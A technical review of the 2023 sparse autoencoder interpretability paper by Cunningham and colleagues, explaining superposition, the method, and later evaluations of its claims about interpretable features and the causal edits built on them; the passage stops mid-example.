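# Cunningham et al.'s 2023 sparse autoencoder paper and how its claims held up

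## The problem, the method and what the authors expected

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rebuilds the internal activity of a larger network from a few reusable parts. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained SAEs on two small language models and found parts whose meanings a person can recognise. One was active almost only on apostrophes, and removing it made the model less likely to predict a following "s". The work is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain how a trained network computes its outputs. Less than three weeks later, the AI company Anthropic published a similar study, *Towards Monosemanticity* by Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023). The two papers started a large research programme.

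### Neurons and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words), and each layer computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. In a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, a running vector called the residual stream passes through all the layers, and each layer reads from it and adds to it. Each layer also contains an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which consists of neurons with a non-linear activation function. An obvious way to study such a model is to pick a neuron, collect text that activates it, and look for what that text has in common.

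Often the inputs that activate a neuron have nothing in common. Bricken and colleagues describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such a neuron is called polysemantic, as opposed to a monosemantic neuron, which responds to only one thing. Brains have polysemantic neurons too. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) cites the famous "Jennifer Aniston neuron", which also responded to pictures of her co-star Lisa Kudrow. When a polysemantic neuron fires, an observer cannot tell which of its meanings applies. The residual stream is even harder to interpret because it has no neurons. One could rotate the whole space, adjust the weights to match and get a model that behaves identically, so there is little reason to expect any single coordinate to be meaningful.

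One explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model stores more features than it has dimensions, as overlapping directions that are rarely active together. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that this can happen in tiny networks. They trained the networks to compress five synthetic features into two dimensions and then recover them through a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When the features were rare, it stored more than two, at angles other than 90 degrees. This overlap causes what Elhage and colleagues call interference, where one active feature looks like slight activity in its neighbours. Interference happens less often when features are rarer.

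For three equally important and equally rare features in two dimensions, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle. Each direction then has a dot product of −1/2 with the other two, so when only one feature is active, the other two get negative values, and the ReLU removes this interference by setting them to zero. Elhage and colleagues also define the fraction of a dimension that a feature occupies as the squared length of its vector, divided by the sum of the squared projections of all feature vectors (its own included) onto its direction. In the triangle this is 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3, so the three features together fill the two dimensions.

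All of this concerns synthetic data, and Elhage and colleagues thought it was very unclear how much would carry over to real networks. Theorists are still working on the hypothesis in 2026, using tools from frame theory and compressed sensing.

Polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition. Bricken and colleagues give a small example with one neuron that is either on or off, and four equally likely, mutually exclusive features, each followed by a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model predicts that case perfectly and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of (3/4) ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for two features, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron. The example persuaded the Anthropic team that forcing neurons to be sparse during training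 would not make them interpretable, and that it was better to decompose an ordinary model after training.

### From toy data to Pythia

If superposition holds, each activation x is a sum of a few ground-truth features, the directions that the model is supposed to use, each multiplied by a strength. Finding those directions from examples of x alone is called sparse dictionary learning, which neuroscientists had studied since the 1990s as a model of the visual cortex. Older methods such as principal component analysis (PCA) return at most as many directions as there are dimensions, which is too few if the model represents more features than that. Infinitely many combinations of, say, 1,024 strengths can produce the same 512 numbers, but assuming that nearly all the strengths are zero makes the problem tractable.

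Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, then at the AI safety company Conjecture, tried the simplest available method in December 2022. They built artificial 256-dimensional activations from 512 known random directions, made some features more common than others and let some occur together, and trained an SAE on the result. They scored the SAE by finding each true direction's highest cosine similarity to any learned direction and averaging these values. With a suitable sparsity penalty, the SAE recovered the true features almost completely, even when its dictionary was several times larger than necessary. The range of suitable penalties spanned almost a factor of ten. The recovery surprised them a little, because an SAE could in principle reconstruct the data well from the wrong directions.

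They had more trouble with a real model. Nobody knows the ground-truth features for the MLP layers of a small six-layer transformer, so they relied on indirect signs, such as whether dictionaries of different sizes found the same directions. The plots differed too much from the toy ones to support a conclusion. A short follow-up on an even smaller model gave a closer match, and they came to suspect that they had trained the earlier SAEs too briefly.

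Hoagy Cunningham and Logan Riggs reproduced the toy result and released their code, whereas Conjecture's was proprietary. In *Replication Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Small Transformers*, they studied a transformer with a 32-dimensional residual stream and found more recurring features than the layer had dimensions. Robert Huben contributed comments and simulations. Cunningham and Riggs also corrected a flaw in the loss. The original code divided the sparsity penalty by the dictionary size, so the right penalty seemed to depend on that size. Bricken and colleagues had been exploring SAEs as one of several approaches, and they credit the Conjecture group with focusing on SAEs.

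Cunningham and colleagues posted their paper on 15 September 2023 and last revised it on 4 October, the day *Towards Monosemanticity* appeared. They also presented it as a poster at a NeurIPS workshop that year. The proceedings of ICLR 2024, a leading machine learning conference, list it under the same title, but with Huben as first author and Logan Riggs named as Logan Smith. Cunningham et al. (2023) and Huben et al. (2024) are therefore the same work.

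### The method

The SAE has one hidden layer. Given an activation x with d numbers, it computes

c = ReLU(Mx + b)

x̂ = Mᵀc

Here M is a matrix with one row per dictionary feature, b is a list of biases, c holds the strength of each dictionary feature, and x̂ is the reconstruction. A dictionary feature is thus a direction (a row of M) together with a rule for when it is active. Training adjusts M and b to minimise

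L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + α(c₁ + c₂ + … )

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second penalizes the sum of the feature activations, weighted by a coefficient α that the researcher sets. Counting the active features would measure sparsity more directly, but a count provides no gradient for training, so the sum is the usual substitute.

M has R times d rows. With R = 2 and a 512-dimensional activation, that makes 1,024 rows and about 524,000 entries. When R is above 1, the dictionary can hold more features than the activation has dimensions, which superposition requires. Cunningham and colleagues tried ratios from 0.5 to 8.

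They fixed every row of M to length one. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, for example by making a feature vector ten times as long and its strength a tenth as large.

The autoencoder uses the same matrix to detect features and to rebuild the activation, a choice known as tied weights. Cunningham and colleagues expected the direction that detects a feature to be the same, or nearly the same, as the one that defines it. Tying the weights also halves the memory and leaves only one direction per feature to interpret. They saw no loss of performance on the residual stream but some on MLP layers, where separate matrices kept more features in use.

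The bias acts as a threshold. In *Autointerpretation Finds Sparse Coding Beats Alternatives*, a post from the summer before the paper, Cunningham explains that a positive projection onto a feature's direction is weak evidence that the feature is present, because interference from other features produces many small positive values. A negative bias followed by a ReLU sets these small values to zero. The biases were learned without any constraint on their sign, and in practice they were always negative.

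The authors used Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, open language models from the research group EleutherAI, whose residual streams have 512 and 1,024 dimensions. They ran each model over text from the Pile, a large public corpus, saved the activations at one layer, and trained an SAE on 5 to 50 million of them for one to three passes. A run took less than an hour on a single A40 graphics card. For the residual stream they mostly set α to 0.00086, after checking how many features stayed in use at different values. Changing α traded accuracy against sparsity smoothly, so they could not identify a correct value from the curve alone.

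### A worked example

In a two-dimensional example, three dictionary features in the triangle arrangement have directions (1, 0), (−1/2, √3/2) and (−1/2, −√3/2). Every bias is −0.1, and the activation is x = (0.9, 0), which is the first feature at strength 0.9.

The projections onto the three directions are 0.9, −0.45 and −0.45. Adding the bias gives 0.8, −0.55 and −0.55, and the ReLU leaves c = (0.8, 0, 0). The reconstruction is x̂ = (0.8, 0) and the squared error is 0.1² = 0.01. At α = 0.00086 the sparsity term is 0.00086 × 0.8 = 0.000688, for a total loss of 0.010688. The right feature is active, but the bias makes its strength 0.1 too low. The benefit of the bias is that it keeps all three features at zero on a faint stray input such as (−0.1, 0), where the second and third would otherwise both activate at 0.05.

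The penalty is small compared with the error, but it determines which of several equally accurate reconstructions has the lowest loss. The three directions sum to zero, so strengths of (1.3, 0.5, 0.5) also produce (0.8, 0). Their penalty is 0.00086 × 2.3 = 0.001978, nearly three times the penalty for the version with a single active feature.

The example also shows how much the method depends on sparsity in the data. Suppose the first two features are both present at 0.9. Each lowers the other's projection to 0.45, so the SAE outputs 0.35 for both, and the squared error rises to about 0.30. If all three are present at 0.9, they cancel and the activation is (0, 0), the same as when none is present, so no decoder could tell the two cases apart.

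### What the authors hoped for

Cunningham and colleagues expected the method to help researchers map a model's circuits (the chains of features it uses to compute something), make targeted edits to its behaviour, and understand its representations in general. They had found that one simple behaviour, completing a sentence with the right person's name, depended on relatively few dictionary features. Because they had trained the dictionary without any task in mind, they expected the same of similar behaviours, but conceded that "more work is needed to confirm this suspicion".

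Their largest hope was enumerative safety, an idea they take from Elhage and colleagues. The plan is to list all of a model's features, explain its computations in terms of them, and so guarantee that it will not do something dangerous, such as deceive its users. Cunningham and colleagues call this "an ambitious dream" and write only that they hope their techniques "also provide a step towards achieving this ambition". Their caution was warranted, because a dangerous computation could run through something the list omits, and their own dictionaries did not reproduce activations in full. The guarantee also requires that a complete list of features can exist. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, a later essay, describes enumeration as presupposing a strong version of the view that models consist of features, and its author thinks that strong version is probably untrue.

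### What *Towards Monosemanticity* added

The Anthropic team applied almost the same loss to a much simpler model, with far more data.

| | Cunningham and colleagues | Bricken and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Pythia-70M (6 layers) and Pythia-410M (24 layers) | A purpose-built transformer with one layer |
| Activations | Mainly the residual stream | An MLP layer of 512 neurons |
| Dictionary size | 0.5 to 8 times the dimensions | 1 to 256 times the neurons (512 to 131,072 features) |
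| Training data | 5 to 50 million activations | 8 billion activations |
| Weights | Tied | Separate encoder and decoder |
| Evaluation | Automated scoring against other decompositions; edits to the model on a name-completion task; case studies | Blinded human scoring; automated scoring; detailed studies of single features |

Two of the technical differences relate to weaknesses in the earlier method. On MLP layers, Cunningham and colleagues found many dead features, which never activate; in a dictionary with twice as many features as neurons, fewer than half the features might be active enough to score. Bricken and colleagues periodically reset dead features to match inputs that the SAE was reconstructing badly. They also untied the weights, which lets a feature's encoder and decoder directions differ, after noticing that the encoder directions of similar features tilt apart, making the features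 easier to distinguish. Neel Nanda, an outside researcher who replicated their main results on another one-layer model, measured a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between a feature's encoder and decoder directions, which is evidence against the assumption that the two should match.

The evaluation was also more thorough. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens, but 81% of the tokens on which one feature was active and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. Removing that feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. One of the authors then scored 162 features and neurons on a 14-point scale, without knowing which were which. The examples ranged evenly from weak to strong activations, because many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic when they are strongly active. The median neuron scored 0 and the median feature sample scored 12. Replacing the MLP layer's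 activations with the SAE's output preserved 79% of the layer's contribution to the model's predictions.

Bricken and colleagues also found that one feature in a small dictionary can become several in a larger one, which they called feature splitting. Their dictionary of 512 features had one that responded to base64, a way of writing binary data as text. The dictionary of 4,096 had three, including one for base64 that encodes ordinary text, and the dictionary of 16,384 had many more. This made it unclear whether a model has a definite number of features to find.

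The abstract of Cunningham and colleagues' paper makes three claims: that dictionary features are easier to interpret than the alternatives, that they pinpoint the causes of a behaviour more finely than earlier decompositions, and that a scalable method can resolve superposition in language models. Their sparse autoencoders (SAEs) needed orders of magnitude less compute than the Pythia models. Bricken and colleagues were more concerned about scaling. They calculated that an SAE with 100 features per neuron on an MLP layer of 10,000 neurons would have about 20 billion parameters, and that training it might take more compute than training the model it was meant to explain. They also acknowledged that their results might not generalise beyond the one-layer model they studied, a favourable case because its features act almost linearly on the output, but they cited Cunningham and colleagues' multilayer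 work as reassurance.

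## Claim one: the features are easier to interpret than the alternatives

A dictionary with thousands of features is too large to interpret by hand, so Cunningham and colleagues used language models. They adapted a protocol that OpenAI researchers had published in May 2023 for explaining single neurons. The abstract claims only that the features are more interpretable as measured by automated methods, so the claim depends on what their score measures.

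### How the score works

The protocol has four steps for each feature:

1. Take a 64-token fragment from each of the first 50,000 lines of OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. Record the feature's activation on every token, rescaled to whole numbers from 0 to 10.
2. Find the 20 fragments with the highest activations and show five of them to GPT-4, along with the activation on each token. GPT-4 writes a short description of what activates the feature.
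3. Give the description to GPT-3.5 and have it predict the activation on each token of ten new fragments. Five are highly activating, and five come at random from the fragments where the activation varies.
4. Compute the correlation between the predicted and actual activations over these 640 tokens.

The correlation is the feature's autointerpretability score. A score near 1 means the description predicts the activations almost perfectly, and a score near 0 means it doesn't help predict them. Cunningham et al. used GPT-3.5 for the predictions because the scoring requires the model's output probabilities, which OpenAI's public API did not return for GPT-4.

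The paper lists the first five features in its dictionary for layer 1 of the residual stream. The dictionary's order is arbitrary, so these five are a fairer sample than hand-picked examples.

| Feature | GPT-4's description, shortened | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Parts of people's names, especially surnames | 0.33 |
| 1 | Actions by a subject or object | −0.11 |
| 2 | The letter W and words that begin with it | 0.55 |
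| 3 | The number 5 and, more weakly, personal names and some nouns | 0.57 |
| 4 | Legal terms and court cases | 0.19 |

The mean score is about 0.31. The best score, 0.57, corresponds to only about a third of the variance in the feature's activations. That feature's description covers two unrelated things, the number 5 and personal names, so a high score means that a description predicts the activations well, not that the feature is monosemantic.

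A clear feature can also score badly because GPT-4 described it badly. In a July 2023 post with an early version of the comparison, Cunningham gives the example of a feature that scored 0.38. GPT-4 described it as the dollar sign, but it was also active on pound and euro signs. Cunningham thought a description covering other currencies would have scored higher. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, a later paper involving EleutherAI, argues more generally that such scores are hard to separate from the quality of the explanation.

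The score also penalizes overly broad descriptions too little. In 2024, researchers at EleutherAI gave the example of a feature that responds to "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word stop" could still get a high correlation, because randomly chosen text rarely contains "stop" in other contexts.

### The comparison on Pythia-70M

Cunningham and colleagues scored 150 features per method at each layer of Pythia-70M's residual stream, comparing the dictionary features with four alternatives: the stream's individual coordinates (the default basis), random directions, principal component analysis (PCA), and independent component analysis (ICA). PCA finds directions at right angles to one another, starting with the one along which the activations vary most. ICA looks for directions whose values are as statistically independent as possible, which in practice means values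 far from a normal distribution. Sparse features have such values, since they are usually zero and occasionally large, so ICA is the closest of the four to an SAE, and it also performed best of the four.

In the early layers, the dictionary features scored far higher than all four alternatives, but their lead shrank with depth. They were level with ICA by layer 4 and hardly better than the baselines in layer 5, the last. Cunningham et al. suggested that either the SAEs or the scoring method might work less well in later layers. Features there may be more complex, and their effect on the output may describe them better than the text that activates them, but GPT-4 was given only the text.

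Simple features may also explain part of the early-layer lead. EleutherAI researchers placed tokens that normally activate a feature among 19 random tokens and checked whether the feature was still active. In GPT-2's early layers, a substantial share of SAE features stayed active, so they respond to particular tokens whatever the context. Such features are easy to describe and predict. If Pythia-70M's early layers are similar, part of the lead comes from features that do little more than identify the current token.

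Cunningham had already found in his July post that the choice of test fragments could reverse a ranking of methods. On layer 2 of Pythia-70M's residual stream, the dictionary features scored no higher than the default basis on the mixture of top and random fragments. When he scored the two types separately, the dictionary features beat every baseline on both.

The reversal happened because some coordinates of the residual stream stay high throughout a fragment, such as one made up mostly of numbers. A description such as "numeric values" is enough to tell that fragment from a random one, even if it doesn't help predict which tokens within the fragment have higher activations. Suppose a coordinate has activations 7, 9, 7, 9 on four tokens of a top fragment and 0, 2, 0, 2 on four tokens of a random one, and the predictions are 7, 7, 9, 9 and 0, 0, 2, 2. The correlation within each fragment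 is zero, but over all eight tokens it is 0.92.

Cunningham et al. kept the mixture as their main measure because random fragments alone would rarely include a strong activation in a sample of 640 tokens. As a control, they repeated the scoring with only random fragments. All the scores fell considerably, but the dictionary features still consistently beat the baselines, especially in the early layers.

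The bias gives each dictionary feature a threshold, whereas a PCA direction is active on half of the space. To control for this difference, Cunningham and colleagues also let only the K strongest PCA or ICA directions be active on each token, with K equal to the average number of active features in an SAE. This accounted for at most a small fraction of the lead. In the July post, Cunningham had instead removed the bias from the dictionary features for an MLP layer, and they still beat both neurons and random directions.

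The ICA baseline used less data than the SAEs, and the controls did not address this. Because ICA converges slowly, Cunningham et al. ran it on about 4 million residual-stream activations, while they trained the SAEs on 5 to 50 million. More data might have improved ICA, which already matched the SAEs in layer 4.

Dictionaries with half as many features as the residual stream has dimensions also scored about as high as larger ones. Larger dictionaries reconstruct the activations more accurately, so they explain more of the model at a similar level of interpretability. But because small dictionaries score about as well, a high score alone is not evidence of superposition.

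### The apostrophe feature

The paper's evidence for monosemanticity comes from case studies, chiefly one of an apostrophe feature. Cunningham and colleagues plotted which tokens activated the feature at each strength. Most were apostrophes, especially at high strengths, while the weaker activations included similar tokens such as other punctuation. Removing the feature affected the model's predictions of "s" in the way one would expect if it represented apostrophes in possessives and contractions such as "let's". Separate features activated on the apostrophes in words like "I'll" and "don't".

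Cunningham et al. found their apostrophe feature by running a short sentence through the model and checking which features were most active on an apostrophe. The most active feature mainly read from an outlier dimension, a coordinate of the residual stream with unusual values. The second was a feature for the apostrophe in names like O'Brien, and the third was the one they presented. For contrast, they showed the residual stream coordinate that best represented apostrophes. Apostrophes made up a large share of that coordinate's strongest activations but very little of the rest.

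This is good evidence that an SAE can find a monosemantic feature where no single coordinate is monosemantic. It does not show how common such features are, because Cunningham et al. searched for one, and their plots only work for features that respond to a small set of tokens. Bricken et al.'s blinded scoring is better evidence about typical features, although it comes from a one-layer model.

### Transformers with random weights

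All four baselines in the 2023 comparison were other ways of splitting up the same trained model's activations. Beating them is evidence that dictionary features are easier to describe than those alternatives, but it does not show that the features reflect anything the model learned to compute. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, treats these as separate claims that need different evidence. A description has semantic interpretability if it predicts a feature's behaviour, and an explanation has mechanistic faithfulness if it identifies computations that the original model uses.

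Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested the link between the score and learned computation in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised copies of the same models. Some copies had Pythia's weights from before training. In others, the researchers replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, either throughout the model or everywhere except the embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the model's input and output. As a negative control, they fed a trained model a fresh random vector every time a token appeared, so that no token had a consistent representation.

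Heap and colleagues mainly used a test called fuzzing, which EleutherAI introduced in 2024, instead of the 2023 score. The 2023 score requires predicting an activation for every token, which takes more than thirty times as much prompt text. In fuzzing, a language model reads a feature's description along with passages in which some tokens are marked, and judges whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the feature. Heap and colleagues scored these judgements by the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect judgement. EleutherAI found a correlation of 0.61 between the 2023 score and the average accuracy on fuzzing and a related test, so the scores are related but not interchangeable.

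On Pythia-6.9B, with 100 features sampled from each SAE, the curves for the trained and randomised models overlapped, while the negative control was close to guessing. Reconstruction measures were also often similar. A subset of the experiments gave similar results with ten times as much training data. The gap between trained and random models was wider in small models such as Pythia-70M, which was used for the 2023 scores. Bricken and colleagues had also found a clear difference in their one-layer model. The overlap is therefore weaker evidence against the original comparison than against later uses of the score on larger models.

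A network with random weights still receives structured input, because each token always enters as the same vector and most words are rare. Heap and colleagues point out that if an activation x is a sparse mixture of features, x = Dz, then multiplying it by any weight matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. This changes the features' directions but not their sparse strengths z, so an SAE can still find the features. In toy experiments, random two-layer networks made their inputs look sparser. They left open whether random transformers mainly preserve sparse structure or add to it.

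The features in trained and randomised models differed more than their scores did. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. The spread grew with depth in trained models but stayed low in randomised ones, because most of their features responded to only one token or a few. Features in randomised models that did respond to many different tokens tended to score low. Only the trained models had features that responded to many different tokens and still matched their descriptions well.

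The examples in the paper's appendix support this, and they also show how descriptions can make features seem more abstract than they are. One feature from a randomised model has a description about tasks, responsibilities and jobs, but in all three of its top examples it is active only on the word "tasks". Another is described as responding to adjectives of size but is active only on "small".

Replies to the study mostly accepted the result but disputed its implications. In the online discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one commenter argued that the scores were similar because features for single tokens are the easiest to describe. The commenter recalled that Bricken and colleagues had run a random-weights control in 2023 and had also found many single-token features, such as ones for "span" and "nature". Other features were active in seemingly arbitrary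 parts of LaTeX or code, and they could not find interpretations that made much sense. Bricken and colleagues concluded that training creates richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone. Another commenter was unsurprised that SAEs learn features of the data rather than of the model.

Heap and colleagues do not dispute that SAEs can find learned features. They first titled their paper *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*, then changed the title to criticize the metrics rather than SAEs, and their evidence supports the later title. A high average score does not establish that an SAE has found learned computation, since a random network can produce one too. The entropy results are evidence that trained models do contain something more than random networks, although the researchers call that analysis preliminary and do not treat entropy as a direct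 measure of abstractness.

### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and randomised parts of the SAE instead. Modern SAEs usually have untied weights, so the researchers could randomise the encoder, which detects features, separately from the decoder, which holds the directions for rebuilding the activation. They compared fully trained SAEs with three restricted versions:

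- **Frozen decoder:** the directions are random and never change.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions start at random and can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.
- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder's directions are random and never change, and training adjusts only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

The soft-frozen version came from an observation about ordinary training. After 5% of the steps, one SAE already explained 80% of the variance in the activations, compared with 86% at the end, even though most of its decoder directions had barely moved. The researchers suspected that SAEs might do well by using nearly random directions efficiently.

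Their interpretability test also differed from the 2023 one. GPT-4o-mini wrote a description for each of 200 features and then judged whether the feature was active in each of 100 passages. Half of the passages activated the feature, so guessing would score 0.5. The headline result is 0.87 for a restricted SAE, the soft-frozen version, against 0.90 for a fully trained one. The body of the paper gives 0.88 for the soft-frozen version.

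They also ran two tests of usefulness. Sparse probing measures how well the single most relevant feature identifies a concept, such as a text's sentiment or programming language. Causal editing swaps feature values to change one fact without changing others, for example to make the model place Paris in Japan but keep French as the city's language. The results below are for layer 12 of Google's Gemma-2-2B with one common SAE design, averaged over three runs.

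| SAE | Variance explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The abstract reports that the baselines match full training, with 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. These figures come from different baselines, since the frozen decoder did best at probing and the soft-frozen decoder did best at editing. No single baseline matched full training on everything. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Meta's Llama-3-8B, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons. But small differences are hard to interpret in either direction, because Chanin's audit of the benchmark suite that supplies both tests, *Are Sparse Autoencoder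 Benchmarks Reliable?*, found that its metrics are noisy and often poor at distinguishing better SAEs from worse ones.

The editing score averages two things, whether the target fact changes and whether the other facts stay the same, so an edit that does nothing should score about 0.5. One restricted SAE on Llama explained none of the variance and did no better than guessing on probing, yet it scored 0.485 on editing. The fully trained SAE of the same design scored 0.527. All the SAEs on that model and on the later Gemma layer scored close to 0.5, so their similar scores are weak evidence that random parts work as well as learned ones. The scores in the table are more informative because the fully trained SAEs score well above 0.5 there.

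The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A direction can keep a similarity of 0.8 with its random start and still reach 0.6 with another direction at right angles to that start, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In Gemma's residual stream, which has 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically has a similarity of only about 0.02 with any given feature, so training can move each direction much closer to a real feature. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given feature having a similarity of at least 0.8 with any starting direction is below 10⁻³¹⁵, but this rules out only close matches. Their case is supported by the results of raising the required similarity to 0.95, which lowered the probing score only from 0.66 to 0.64 and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68.

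More importantly for this claim, the encoder was trained in both decoder versions. The encoder determines when a feature is active, and the interpretability score depends on that. The strong scores with frozen or nearly frozen decoders therefore show that a feature can have an interpretable activation pattern without a learned output direction, but not that random activation patterns are interpretable. The version with a frozen encoder tests that directly, and it did much worse, with only about 30% of its features scoring above 0.7. Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a criticism of evaluation methods and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

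The 2023 work had a similar control, a baseline of random directions. Because Cunningham and colleagues tied the weights, freezing them at random values would have left little more than random directions with thresholds. In the July post, Cunningham also gave the random directions a negative bias and a ReLU, which did not noticeably improve their scores on the mixture of top and random fragments. Both studies thus found learned activation patterns easier to describe than random ones, though they used different models and different scores.

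## Claim two: the features pinpoint what causes a behaviour

A feature can have a clear description and still have no effect on the model's output. Cunningham and colleagues tested for a causal role by editing features inside a model and measuring how its predictions changed on one task.

### The name-completion experiment

The task was indirect object identification (IOI), completing a sentence such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to" with the right name. Cunningham and colleagues used activation patching, which replaces part of a model's activation with its value from another input. For each sentence they wrote a counterfactual with a different answer, for example by changing Bob to Vanessa. They then tried to make the model output "Vanessa" when given the sentence about Bob.

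The main results come from layer 11 of Pythia-410M's residual stream. The procedure was:

1. Run the model on the counterfactual sentence. Save its output and the strength of every dictionary feature at every token.
2. Run the model on the original sentence up to layer 11 and compute the feature strengths there.
3. Choose a set F of features. At each token, change the activation x to x′ = x + Σ (c̄ⱼ − cⱼ)fⱼ, summing over the features in F. Here fⱼ is a feature's direction, cⱼ is its strength in the original sentence and c̄ⱼ is its strength in the counterfactual.
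4. Let the model finish its computation and compare its output with the one saved in step 1.

The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ p ln(p/q), where p is a token's probability in the patched model, q is its probability in the counterfactual run, and the sum covers all tokens. It is zero when the two distributions are identical. If the counterfactual run gives "Vanessa" a probability of 0.9 and "Bob" 0.1, and the patched model gives each 0.5, the divergence is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51.

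The researchers chose F using ACDC, an algorithm for finding the parts of a network that matter for a task. They treated each feature's contribution to the divergence as independent, averaged over 50 sentences, and got an ordering in which each further patch usually helps less than the one before. They then patched the first feature, the first two, and so on. They ran ACDC separately for each decomposition, so PCA had its own ordering.

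The sparse dictionaries needed fewer patches and smaller changes to the activation than PCA to reach a given divergence. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty did not have this advantage, which is evidence that the advantage came from sparsity and not from using an autoencoder.

No sparse dictionary brought the divergence to zero. The edit changes only what the dictionary can represent, so even with every feature patched, the activation still contains the reconstruction error from the original sentence, including any information about Bob in that error. Dictionaries with a stronger sparsity penalty reconstructed activations less accurately, and the lowest divergence they reached was higher. PCA can bring the divergence to zero because patching all its components replaces the whole activation.

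This is fairly narrow support for the claim. The experiment covers one task with a fixed sentence pattern and compares the features only with PCA and the non-sparse dictionary. PCA is a weak baseline here because the directions along which activations vary most may have nothing to do with names. The experiment omits ICA, the strongest baseline in the interpretability comparison, as well as directions found with knowledge of the task. The measure also doesn't take into account what the patched features mean, so it cannot show that the features that mattered were the interpretable ones.

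### The parenthesis circuit

Cunningham and colleagues also traced how features in one layer activate features in the next. They started from a feature in the last layer of Pythia-70M that raises the probability of a closing parenthesis. In 20 contexts where its activation was at least half its maximum, they removed each feature of the previous layer in turn and ranked those features by how much the last-layer feature's activation fell. They repeated this for the highest-ranked features to build a tree reaching back through the layers. They interpreted some of the earlier features as responding to text that comes before a closing parenthesis, such as dates and acronyms.

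The tree is a single example with manually written labels, but it is based on interventions. An attempt to read the connections directly from the model's weights, which took less computation, found nothing meaningful.

Sam Marks and colleagues extended the idea in 2024 with sparse feature circuits. They tested which features affect a task and, as Lamsiyah and colleagues note, included the reconstruction error as nodes in the circuit. Later attribution graphs use transcoders, which are related to SAEs but approximate what a component computes instead of rebuilding its activations. These graphs are very large, so researchers prune them to make them readable.

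### A comparison with supervised features

IOI allows a harder test than a comparison with PCA because researchers already know much about how one model performs the task. In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues identified the attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) that GPT-2 Small uses for it. The heads detect which name occurs twice and where, then copy the other name. Three attributes therefore describe each sentence: the indirect object's name, the subject's name and which name comes first.

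In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) used these attributes to build a supervised dictionary. Its vector for "the indirect object is Mary" is the average activation over sentences where that is true, minus the average over all sentences. To change John to Mary, they subtracted John's vector and added Mary's. They counted an edit as accurate if the model then predicted the same token as it did with the real activation from a sentence where Mary is the indirect object.

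For the SAEs, they let an algorithm pick which features to remove and add to get as close as possible to that real activation. The features did not have to match the three attributes, so an SAE with a different but equally useful decomposition could still do well. They also measured how much of the original activation each edit removed, since replacing the whole activation would succeed without separating anything.

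When limited to two features, standard SAEs trained on IOI sentences did markedly worse than the supervised dictionary. Two newer designs, also trained on IOI sentences, were competitive with it: gated SAEs, which compute separately whether a feature is active and how strongly, and top-K SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the strongest features. Standard SAEs trained on general web text did even worse than those trained on IOI sentences.

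In Makelov, Lange and Nanda's 2024 preprint of the same study, the researchers often had to edit 32 or more features of the SAEs trained on web text to get a statistically significant effect, while the supervised edits swapped one feature for another. These SAEs performed about as well as SAEs trained on the task with random, frozen decoder directions. They are the closest match to the 2023 dictionaries, which were also standard SAEs trained on general text, although the edits were to attention heads in a different model and the researchers had not tuned their SAEs exhaustively. The result weakens the 2023 expectation that a dictionary not trained for any particular task would explain many behaviours with a few features each.

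The preprint also describes how an SAE can miss a cause altogether. In one attention head, the subject's name and the indirect object's name affected the output about equally. SAEs consistently learned features for individual indirect objects but not for many subjects, whose supervised vectors were slightly shorter. When the researchers shrank the indirect-object vectors, the SAEs learned more subject features. The training loss favours features that account for more of the activation, whether or not they matter more for the output.

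### When a patch works by an unusual route

A patch can change the answer even if the model does not normally use the patched direction. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed how this can happen. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, with values (1, 0) for sentence A and (−1, 0) for sentence B. Later layers ignore the first coordinate. Changing the second would change the output, but it is zero for both sentences.

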